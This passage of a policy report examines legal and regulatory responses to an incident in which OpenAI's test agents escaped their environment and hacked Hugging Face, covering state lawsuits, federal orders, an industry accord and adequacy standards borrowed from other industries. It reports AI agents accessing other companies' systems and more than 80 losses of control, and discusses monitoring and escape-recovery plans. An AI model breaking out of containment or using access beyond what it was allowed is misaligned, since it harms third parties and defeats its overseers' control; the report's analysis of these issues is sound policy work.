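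The complaint includes no claim under SB 53. Its caption lists only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, and the reports by Reuters, the Associated Press and CBS News give no explanation from Bonta for the omission. Likely reasons include the Act's narrow definition of catastrophic risk and the difficulty of showing that OpenAI had broken its framework, which would probably have started with an argument over what the framework meant, as The Midas Project's complaint did. Bonta could still invoke SB 53 later, because the Unfair Competition Law treats a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice.

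Bonta is seeking injunctions, civil penalties, the return of money or property that OpenAI acquired through unfair competition, and any profits from the alleged misconduct. The penalties are up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two OpenAI entities would owe up to $400,000 in total, though a count based on the number of people misled could be far higher. An injunction could matter much more than the penalties. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that it would force OpenAI to install monitoring systems and secure its test environments. This would make "we test in secure environments" a legal obligation. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

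### Florida and the Federal Trade Commission

Florida is seeking a more drastic remedy. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, mostly over ChatGPT's effects on users. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists ten claims, including deceptive practices, negligence, product liability and public nuisance. On 28 September Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case continues. It would stop OpenAI from developing any AI model "without independent third-party guardrails and approval", according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). It would also bar minors in Florida from ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from misrepresenting the chatbot's safety.

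In effect, Florida wants a state judge in Highlands County to create the licensing system that Congress has not passed. *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026) reports the state's view that it must show a substantial likelihood of winning but need not separately prove irreparable harm, as private plaintiffs usually must. The scope of the order is harder to justify. Most of the lawsuit concerns how OpenAI designed and marketed a chatbot, and courts generally try to keep an interim order closely tied to the wrongs in the case. Proof that OpenAI misled parents would support an order about advertising more easily than a ban on training models.

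Uthmeier tries to close the gap by citing Altman's calls for the industry to slow down. He argues in a brief, quoted in Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*, that OpenAI has "publicly endorsed" the injunction. Three days before he filed, OpenAI announced that it was pausing the training of its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The pause makes an emergency order look less urgent, but it also suggests that OpenAI could tolerate one. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

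A dispute about which court should hear the case had already delayed it for part of the summer. OpenAI moved it to federal court, arguing that Florida's reference to a federal law on children's privacy raised a federal question, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). On 10 July, Florida asked for the case to be returned to state court. A judge sent it back in September, according to Dickerson's *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026).

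Eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October. They also rely on consumer law and did not wait for federal AI rules (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). They want penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. No accepted test for such alignment exists, so a judge who granted the order would have to create one or appoint someone to do so.

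The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could act against the whole industry at once, and it opened an industry-wide investigation after the Hugging Face attack. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), and it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. To win a case, it would have to show that a company deceived consumers about something that mattered to them or treated them unfairly. Under federal law, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. "Likely to cause" would let the FTC act before an injury occurs, but Myrow warns that such investigations can take years.

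### Plaintiffs whom nobody hacked

Hugging Face chose not to sue OpenAI, but the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) did so on 29 September. It asked a San Francisco court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems and to order changes to the company's development practices. LASST says that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, and it is suing under the state's Unfair Competition Law.

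A private plaintiff under that law must have lost money or property. LASST concedes that, as far as it knows, no AI has hacked it. It claims a loss because it had to "divert resources from its normal activities" to inform regulators and the public about the incident, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. OpenAI can argue that informing regulators about AI accidents is a normal activity for an AI safety group.

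LASST must also prove that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's computers "knowingly", although no employee told the agents to do so. It relies on a California statute in force since January 2026. As quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the statute prevents a company that developed or used an AI from defending itself by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". LASST must still show that OpenAI acted knowingly, and its best evidence may be the warnings that OpenAI's staff received in May and June. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

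LASST's lawyers also helped bring the most ambitious of these cases. On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that the plaintiffs want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying any new AI models. They argue that frontier development is an unfair business practice because it creates a public nuisance, and, like LASST, they count the resources they diverted as their loss.

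Most of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the defendants. The complaint quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25%, and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". These admissions are alarming, but they concern the future of AI in general. To halt Meta's next model, the plaintiffs would have to show that Meta's conduct threatens the public enough to justify stopping it. The judge would also have to weigh the technology's benefits, and California courts can decline unfair competition claims that would require them to set complex economic policy. The case has only begun. It seems very unlikely to halt the whole industry, though the court might issue a narrower order against a company with a record of escapes.

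### How a published plan becomes evidence

Even where no statute requires a preparedness plan, plaintiffs in a deception case can treat it as a promise and use it against the company that wrote it. Florida's first complaint opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT was "Built with safety in mind", followed by the words "Not so", according to Orlando Weekly. Slogans like that are hard to disprove, and judges often dismiss them as ordinary sales talk. A plan with measurable promises is more useful to a plaintiff because it is easier to show that the company broke them.

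In a negligence case, the court asks whether the company behaved as a reasonable one would have. The company's plan serves as a benchmark because it suggests which precautions the company thought necessary and could afford. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that Florida has asked for a ruling that OpenAI breached its duty of care to consumers. A rival's stricter plan could also help Florida by showing that a safeguard was practical. But judges usually treat internal rules as evidence and not as the legal standard, partly because they do not want to punish companies for aiming higher than the law requires. Following industry practice is not a complete defence either. In the 1932 case about the missing radio receivers, the judge held the tug owners responsible even though few others in their trade supplied radios.

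General law therefore gives companies the same incentive to promise little in speeches, blog posts and internal manuals that SB 53 gives them in statutory frameworks. It may also discourage companies from admitting danger. Florida and the non-profits both based their arguments on executives' warnings, and California took its figure of 80 incidents from what OpenAI told investigators.

California's rules of evidence make the incentive slightly perverse. A plaintiff generally can't use repairs made after an accident to prove that the company was negligent before it, because lawmakers did not want to discourage repairs. OpenAI should therefore face little legal risk from writing down its new rules on who may halt a test, whereas the same rules would have been strong evidence against it if it had written them in June and ignored them.

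Promising less helps a company against a charge of deception, but not against nuisance or negligence claims, which do not depend on any promise. A jury may think worse of a developer that had no plan for an escape than of one that had a good plan but made a mistake. Securities law also requires companies selling shares to disclose serious risks, so Anthropic had to describe the danger of a catastrophe to investors. The lawsuits are too recent for anyone to have measured their effect on what companies write, so it is uncertain how these pressures balance out.

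### Whether courts can act in time

The usual objection to relying on courts is that they act only after the damage is done and do not understand the technology. California sued four months after the Hugging Face attack, which is quick for a case of this size, but OpenAI had already built and held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It could easily build several more before a trial.

Supporters of general law reply that courts can issue an injunction before harm occurs. California's Unfair Competition Law lets a court restrain anyone who "proposes to engage" in an unfair practice, and judges have long been able to stop a nuisance before the worst harm occurs. Bonta's suit uses this power to try to prevent the next attack, perhaps on a hospital or a power grid. It does not seek compensation for Hugging Face.

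The reply is legally sound, but a judge needs evidence that the harm is coming. If Bonta had sued in April 2026 to stop OpenAI's cyberattack tests, he could have argued that agents might escape but cited no example, and OpenAI could have answered that its test environment was secure. By November he could cite an attack on another company and more than 80 admitted losses of control. General law is therefore much better at preventing a second accident than a first one. That is good enough if small failures come before large ones, as they did here. Without such warnings, a catastrophe would look like a one in a thousand risk beforehand, and few judges would halt a business over those odds.

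Courts' lack of expertise is a smaller problem than it looks, because judges can hear expert witnesses, as they do in cases about medicines and aircraft, and can appoint neutral experts. Courts can also compel the disclosure of facts that other enforcers miss. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents, could produce "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened". The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had six days and could not examine the earlier warnings, but Bonta's lawyers can ask for every alert and message since May and question the people who wrote them. The public may see little of this evidence if the case settles before trial.

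Courts need expertise even more once a plaintiff has won. A judge who ordered OpenAI to "test safely" would have to define that precisely enough for OpenAI to know when it was violating the order, but flexibly enough to cover future models. Florida's solution is to have an independent third party decide. That reviewer would have to come from the same small pool of evaluators that Illinois, California and the EU's AI Office are already trying to hire from.

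## Voluntary commitments and the case against mandates

Attorneys general, judges and the European Commission can all force a developer to change what it does. Many people in Washington, including President Trump, think that forcing developers does more harm than good, at least for now. Trump said on 29 September 2026 that he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

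People who hold this view can accept that AI could cause a catastrophe. Senator Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, has proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI, but he wants Congress to understand the technology before it imposes broad requirements. There has been no AI catastrophe to measure, and developers still rely on stand-ins to test for abilities such as long-range autonomy. With such evidence, a legislature could easily regulate the wrong thing, or far too much. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) quotes Paul asking, "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?"

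Opponents also fear that a mandated plan would lock in today's methods. Auditors check what a rule requires, so a company that invents a better test may have to keep running the old one as well. This is a good argument against detailed rules like China's question banks, but a weaker one against SB 53, which lets companies choose their methods.

Compliance could also favour the largest companies, because much of the cost is the same whatever a company's size. A hypothetical programme costing $20 million a year would take 4% of revenue from a company earning $500 million and 0.04% from one earning $50 billion. The state laws spare smaller companies the heaviest duties, but a growing company takes on all of them soon after it crosses the threshold. According to a law-firm guide on Mondaq (2026), OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law. It may have welcomed a burden that its rivals can't bear, or it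 may simply have found the law easy to comply with.

Companies complain most often about conflicting state laws. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) of a "patchwork that could disrupt innovation". That may fairly describe state rules on hiring, deepfakes and privacy, but the three frontier laws are much more alike. Illinois allows 72 hours to report most critical safety incidents and California allows 15 days, so a company can satisfy both by meeting the shorter deadline. The guide on Mondaq recommends a single compliance programme for all three states.

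Trump's main argument against mandates is that new restrictions could help China. He said so on 14 September, adding that the government already had enough criminal and regulatory authority over AI companies, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*. How much a restriction would help China depends on what it requires. A licence that delayed each release by six months could seriously harm American companies, but publishing a framework should take them very little time. Trump also says that the United States is "leading by a lot", which, if true, leaves some room for caution.

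Some opponents of mandates distrust the officials who would enforce them. Juan Londoño, a Cato policy analyst, warned that giving the government a say in who receives new models could lead to "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration (Tom's Hardware, *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*). Recent events support his concern. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons, and a federal judge called the move "Orwellian" (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*). Supporters of licensing have to explain why an administration willing to do that would grant licences fairly.

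### The order against state laws

In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that it directed the Justice Department, the Commerce Department and other agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws. Commerce was to restrict some federal broadband money for states with such laws, and other agencies were to consider withholding grants. The order protects developers from state rules without requiring them to take on any safety duty.

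An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, generally requires an act of Congress or a regulation Congress has authorised. A president can tell agencies to sue states or to use whatever discretion they have over grants. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, also said that "an executive order can't block states".

Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the administration's campaign had "stalled in the courts" by June 2026. The article cites no ruling, only a threat by Colorado's attorney general to sue and objections from 22 states and the District of Columbia. California's law remains in force. New York finished amending its law in March and Illinois passed the strictest of the three laws in July, so the order evidently did not deter either state.

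### A voluntary scheme for testing models

The White House issued its second order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Agencies first develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, then decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, which the government helps choose. An earlier draft would have allowed 90 days.

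The order rules out using this section to create mandatory licensing, and a company can refuse to take part without breaking any rule. The scheme also does little about models that developers never plan to share, such as OpenAI's prototype.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that officials had completed the framework's details in August but had not published them. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Companies that sell to the government may well find it hard to refuse to take part. If so, they face the kind of pressure Londoño fears, without the published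 criteria and right of appeal that a licensing statute could provide.

### The September accord

The accord that Trump and six company leaders signed on 29 September fills one page. The leaders came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon were at the White House that day, but neither signed. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company promises to:

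1. run "robust internal controls" on its models during training and deployment, including controls to stop them from hacking other systems;
2. have an internal team make sure that those controls work;
3. bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess them;
4. give an independent committee of its board the job of receiving the reports and seeing that staff fix any problems.

These promises cover training, which SB 53's transparency reports do not. But NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the companies did not settle who will choose the auditors or what standards the auditors will apply. The companies also agreed to no penalties. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that he also promised a committee of about ten people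 and an overseer.

| | Promise | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 order | Agencies will challenge "onerous" state AI laws | The agencies decide which laws are onerous | Developers have no duty to breach; states risk losing grants |
| June 2026 order | Developers may give the government early access to covered models | The NSA and other agencies, using a classified test | No penalty for staying out |
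| September 2026 accord | Controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | Outside auditors, chosen in a way the text leaves open | No penalty |

The signatories included no sanction, but general law might supply one. They declared that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", and a false public promise can be a deceptive practice under state consumer law. An attorney general would struggle to prove that a company's controls were not "robust", but could much more easily prove that it had never hired an auditor or set up the board committee.

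Some companies restrain themselves without a legal order. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the accord. Five developers also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office, test models before release, and by May the office had completed more than 40 assessments. But those tests measure what a model can do and would not necessarily reveal a weak test environment like the one OpenAI's agents escaped. Anthropic and OpenAI have also both loosened earlier promises by rewriting their own frameworks.

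Critics of the accord base their argument on such cases. Two weeks before the signing, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

### Congress in December 2026

Congress has not passed a law that sets safety duties for frontier developers. The proposal with the most support in the House began on 4 June as a draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would stop states from regulating how companies build AI models. In exchange, large frontier developers would have to publish frameworks and hire licensed auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The audits and the limits on states would both expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

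The sponsors later split the draft. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that its safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, and that in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and a combined floor vote in December. In late November, House Republicans still hoped to pass the summer's bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026).

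Senate negotiators considered a stronger measure that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). This would be an adequacy standard, which SB 53 lacks. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that the draft would let officials block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

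Paul made his remark about doctors while blocking a narrower bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted to require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States, with the companies deciding when to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection defeats. Paul objected, so the senators never voted on the merits.

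Eight days later, 26 state attorneys general wrote to Congress, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). Infobae's *Una coalición de fiscales estatales de EEUU pide al Congreso una regulación* (2026) reports that they asked for federal oversight of safety testing by specialists and for public findings after each incident. They also asked Congress not to preempt state laws.

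The November elections strengthened their position. From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would preempt only weaker state laws, but Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. Trump can veto whatever passes. If every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override him. Londono expects the threat of a veto to favour light-touch legislation (2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*).

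### How preemption would change state duties

If Congress passed the June draft, California and New York could no longer enforce their own framework rules, and Illinois would have to postpone the audits due to begin in 2028. Federal duties would replace the state ones, and on paper the federal audits would be more frequent than Illinois's and the penalties larger than California's. States could no longer go further than the federal rules. California, for example, could not adopt its agency's November proposal for independent testing during training, because a law on testing before deployment counts as a law on how companies build models.

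Preemption would leave general consumer protection law in place, so California could probably continue to accuse OpenAI of misleading the public. Its nuisance claim would be more vulnerable to preemption, because OpenAI could argue that an injunction on how it runs its tests is state regulation of development, however old the underlying statute.

The three-year limit adds a risk for both sides. If Congress let the law lapse, the federal duties would end and the states would have to restart enforcement with offices that had been idle. Trahan's approach avoids this by making federal law a minimum and leaving stricter state laws in force. But courts would then have to decide which laws are stricter, which is hard when a state requires a more detailed plan and Congress requires more frequent audits.

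### The record of earlier pledges

The September accord had two well-known predecessors. In July 2023 seven companies made promises to the White House, including to test models before release and protect unreleased weights. Nine more joined later. Jennifer Wang, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues scored all 16 on their public disclosures in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. On protecting weights, 11 of the 16 scored zero. That score may be too harsh, because companies have good reasons not to describe their security in public, but it still means that outsiders could not tell whether most companies had kept the promise.

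At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, later 20, promised to publish safety frameworks and to withhold models whose risks they could not reduce below limits they had set themselves. METR counted 12 published frameworks in early 2025, after the deadline. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's safety documentation weeks later. British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise, Google said it had kept the promise, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

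Supporters of voluntary commitments can reply that the pledges helped make legislation possible, which was more useful than perfect compliance. Legislators could require plans with capability thresholds and matching safeguards partly because companies had shown that they could write them. The chronology supports this reply. Anthropic and OpenAI published such plans in 2023, two years before California legislated, and the same ideas appear among SB 53's ten subjects. The accord's signatories seem to expect the process to continue, since they wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

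However, a pledge can supply the content of a law only if lawmakers pass one, and the administration that sponsored the accord has spent a year trying to stop the states from doing so. Laws now also shape pledges. OpenAI designed its Frontier Governance Framework to match the state laws, and in September signatories promised an outside audit that Illinois had made compulsory in July.

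## When is a plan adequate?

The companies that signed the September accord promised "robust" internal controls but did not settle what makes a control robust. SB 53 leaves a similar gap. Closing it would require an adequacy standard, which legislators could borrow from other industries. Courts and regulators already ask whether precautions in those industries amount to "reasonable care", keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable", give "reasonable assurance", are "credible" or count as "reasonable procedures". The same plan can pass one of these standards and fail another, even though they sound almost interchangeable.

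### Reasonable care

Reasonable care is the usual test in negligence cases, which courts normally decide after an accident. The best-known attempt to make the test precise comes from a case about the *Anna C*, a barge that broke loose from a New York pier in January 1944, hit a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore the previous evening and nobody else noticed the leak.

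Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, reasoned that a barge owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss (L) and the burden of preventing it (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L. If an attendant cost $30 a day, and each day without one had a 1 in 500 chance of a $25,000 loss, the expected loss would be $50 a day, so the owner should have paid for the attendant.

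Learned Hand, the judge who wrote this, soon lost faith in it. Two years later, in *Moisan v. Loftus* (Hand, 1949), a case about a truck that skidded on ice, he wrote that nobody ever has the statistics to estimate the probability of harm. He called such formulas "illusory", useful at best for directing attention to whichever factor decides a case. Wright, a law professor who thinks courts decide negligence by ideas of justice, counted eleven opinions in which Hand mentioned the test and none in which he used it to settle the question.

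The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have imposed a duty of reasonable care on AI developers without waiting for an accident. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to keep these models from posing an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and could not have released a model that posed such a risk. They would also have had to write a safety protocol detailed enough for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether they had followed it. A protocol that said only "We test in secure environments" would probably have been too vague to meet that requirement.

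To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how it compared with developers of similar models, and how rigorously it investigated risks. Comparing developers would have helped little if all their protocols were weak. But the court would have had plenty of evidence, because developers would have kept test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, hired an auditor every year, and had a senior officer assess in writing the risk that following the protocol would not be enough.

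The bill would have covered only part of the Hugging Face attack. Its ban on unreasonable risk exempted training and "reasonable evaluation", so it might not have stopped OpenAI's tests. If the models were large enough, though, OpenAI would have needed security protections and a way to shut the models down in place before training began. It would also have had to report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

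### The dispute over suing before harm

An earlier draft of SB 1047 would have let California seek large penalties over an inadequate protocol even if no harm had occurred. Anthropic (2024) opposed this in a July letter to the Assembly, arguing that the state had no settled best practices to enforce and that officials might order the wrong measures. It cited its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which was still ambiguous at the first product launch after its leaders had spent months refining it.

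Anthropic wanted companies to decide what went into their protocols. Under its proposal, the state could sue before any harm occurred only over a missing or ignored protocol, false statements about it, or an imminent catastrophic risk. If a catastrophe happened and a poor protocol had contributed to it, the developer would share the liability. The threat of liability is weakest for harms too large for the developer to pay for, which is also where Shavell's case for regulation is strongest.

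Legislators accepted part of this. According to *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* by Calvin, who worked for a group backing the bill, they replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" and limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could still have sought an injunction earlier, but Calvin notes that California courts grant one only when a wrongful act threatens irreparable injury. In August, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the revised bill could meaningfully improve prevention of serious risks, but objected that the auditing rules still contained traces of enforcement before harm.

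Newsom (2024) objected in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that the bill targeted the largest and most expensive models and could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous, though he agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". SB 53, which he signed a year later, also selects models by computing power. It looks much like the first half of Anthropic's proposal but omits the second half, under which a bad plan would count against a developer after a catastrophe.

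### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law demands more than Hand's formula does and puts the burden of proof on the company. Employers must reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", a standard specialists call ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). *ALARP "at a glance"*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, quotes the Court of Appeal's 1949 definition. Under that definition, a company weighs the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and can leave out a precaution only by showing that the sacrifice is in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

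The courts have never said how large a disproportion must be to count as gross. HSE gives its inspectors rules of thumb, such as a factor of up to three for risks to workers, two for low risks to the public and ten for high ones. A company that exposed the public to a high risk might therefore have to spend $10 million to avoid $1 million of expected harm. HSE expects companies to start from established good practice, and does not let them use a cost-benefit calculation to justify doing less.

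Offshore oil companies have to make this argument before they operate. In July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that every operator write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Under the current rules, the UK Government's *Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, an installation cannot operate unless HSE and a government minister have jointly accepted its safety case. The operator must then follow the safety case, and departing from it is a breach.

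HSE also sets limits on risk, whereas the EU Code lets each AI developer choose its own risk tiers. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as generally unacceptable whatever the benefits. It considers a yearly risk below one in a million broadly acceptable. It also proposes treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. Above such limits, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for chemical plants, calls for action "almost irrespective of cost". SB 53 also sets a threshold of 50 casualties, but it gives no probability at which the risk becomes too high.

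HSE calls these numbers guidelines to be applied with common sense. It derived the 50-death limit from a study of industrial sites at Canvey Island and warns that the limit may not suit very different risks. In 2025, HSE said it was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change the principles behind the limits.

A safety case can also be nearly worthless. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had concluded that it was safe. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the official review, recalls in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the aircraft's manufacturers took four years to write the safety case and charged several hundred thousand pounds for it. None of the engineers at the Nimrods'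 base took part, and very few knew it existed. The safety case left 40% of the risks open or badly mitigated, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the review's explanation that people assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying, so the work became a "tick-box" exercise.

Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable. He wanted them shorter, written with the people who operate the equipment, and renamed "risk cases", because authors who set out to show that something is safe tend to conclude that it is. He also found that auditors checked the process rather than the substance. A consultant had told an earlier inquiry, into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, that auditors "seldom asked" whether the safety case itself was adequate. Illinois is about to build the same weakness into AI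 audits, which will check whether a developer followed its framework. An independent regulator might have done better than the Ministry of Defence, which both operated the Nimrod and accepted its safety case, though a long, confident document can mislead a regulator too.

### Reasonable assurance

American nuclear regulators test emergency plans by rehearsing them. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted a rule that bars it from licensing a reactor for full power without "reasonable assurance that adequate protective measures can and will be taken" in an emergency. This standard covers both whether the equipment, roads and staff are adequate and whether people would do what the plan expects.

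The rule has 16 planning standards, covering matters such as who takes charge and how people within about ten miles would shelter or leave. A plant must be able to warn state and local officials within 15 minutes of declaring an emergency. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) assesses the surrounding governments' plans, and the NRC makes the final decision. Every two years the plant and those governments practice responding to an accident while federal evaluators watch. If the NRC finds that reasonable assurance is lacking and the operator does not correct the problem within four months, the NRC must decide whether to shut the reactor down.

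The Shoreham plant on Long Island tested the word "will." In 1983, Suffolk County concluded that it could not evacuate its residents safely and refused to take part in planning, and the state government supported the county. The utility, the Long Island Lighting Company, wrote a plan that relied on its own employees to direct traffic and advise the public. It rehearsed the plan in February 1986, and two years later an NRC licensing board ruled that the exercise had revealed fundamental flaws.

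The NRC had already amended its rules in November 1987 so that it could assume local officials would do their best in a real emergency, whatever they said beforehand. A second exercise later in 1988 satisfied FEMA, and the NRC granted a full-power licence in April 1989. By then the utility had agreed to hand the plant to the state for $1. Shoreham had cost roughly $6 billion and never operated commercially.

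The exercise exposed faults that a reader of the plan might have missed, which is a strong argument for the nuclear approach. But the NRC eventually bypassed the county's refusal by changing what it was allowed to assume. A demanding standard can therefore weaken even if its wording stays the same. AI plans would also depend on outsiders. Hugging Face contained the July attack before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible, so a rehearsal inside OpenAI would have missed Hugging Face's part of the response.

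### Credible

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the largest banks operating in the United States to explain how they could go through bankruptcy quickly and in an orderly way. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) review these resolution plans, often called living wills, and can jointly find that a plan is "not credible" or would not allow an orderly bankruptcy. Congress did not define "credible", so the agencies worked out its meaning through guidance and rounds of feedback. They asked, for example, whether a failing bank would have enough cash in the right subsidiaries and whether it could separate and sell its businesses quickly. Because the agencies also supervise or insure the banks, they can compare a plan with what they already know, but the public sees only a summary.

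The FDIC and the Federal Reserve can impose sanctions only if they agree. In August 2014 the FDIC found the plans of 11 large banks not credible, but the Federal Reserve did not join the finding, so it had no formal effect. In April 2016 the two agencies jointly rejected plans from Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo, and gave the banks until October to fix them.

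Four banks corrected the deficiencies in their plans. In December 2016, the agencies decided that Wells Fargo had corrected only one of its three. They barred it from setting up international banking entities or acquiring non-bank subsidiaries, and warned that they would cap the size of its non-bank business if it did not comply by the end of March 2017. Wells Fargo submitted a better plan, and the agencies lifted the restrictions in April 2017.

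Wells Fargo had not failed, but the agencies assumed it had and asked whether its plan would work, so they did not have to estimate the chance of failure. A regulator could do the same for AI by assuming that agents have escaped and asking how the developer would find and stop every copy. This avoids arguing over the probability of an escape, but ignoring that probability is a serious limitation, since a developer with an excellent recovery plan could still let far too many escapes happen.

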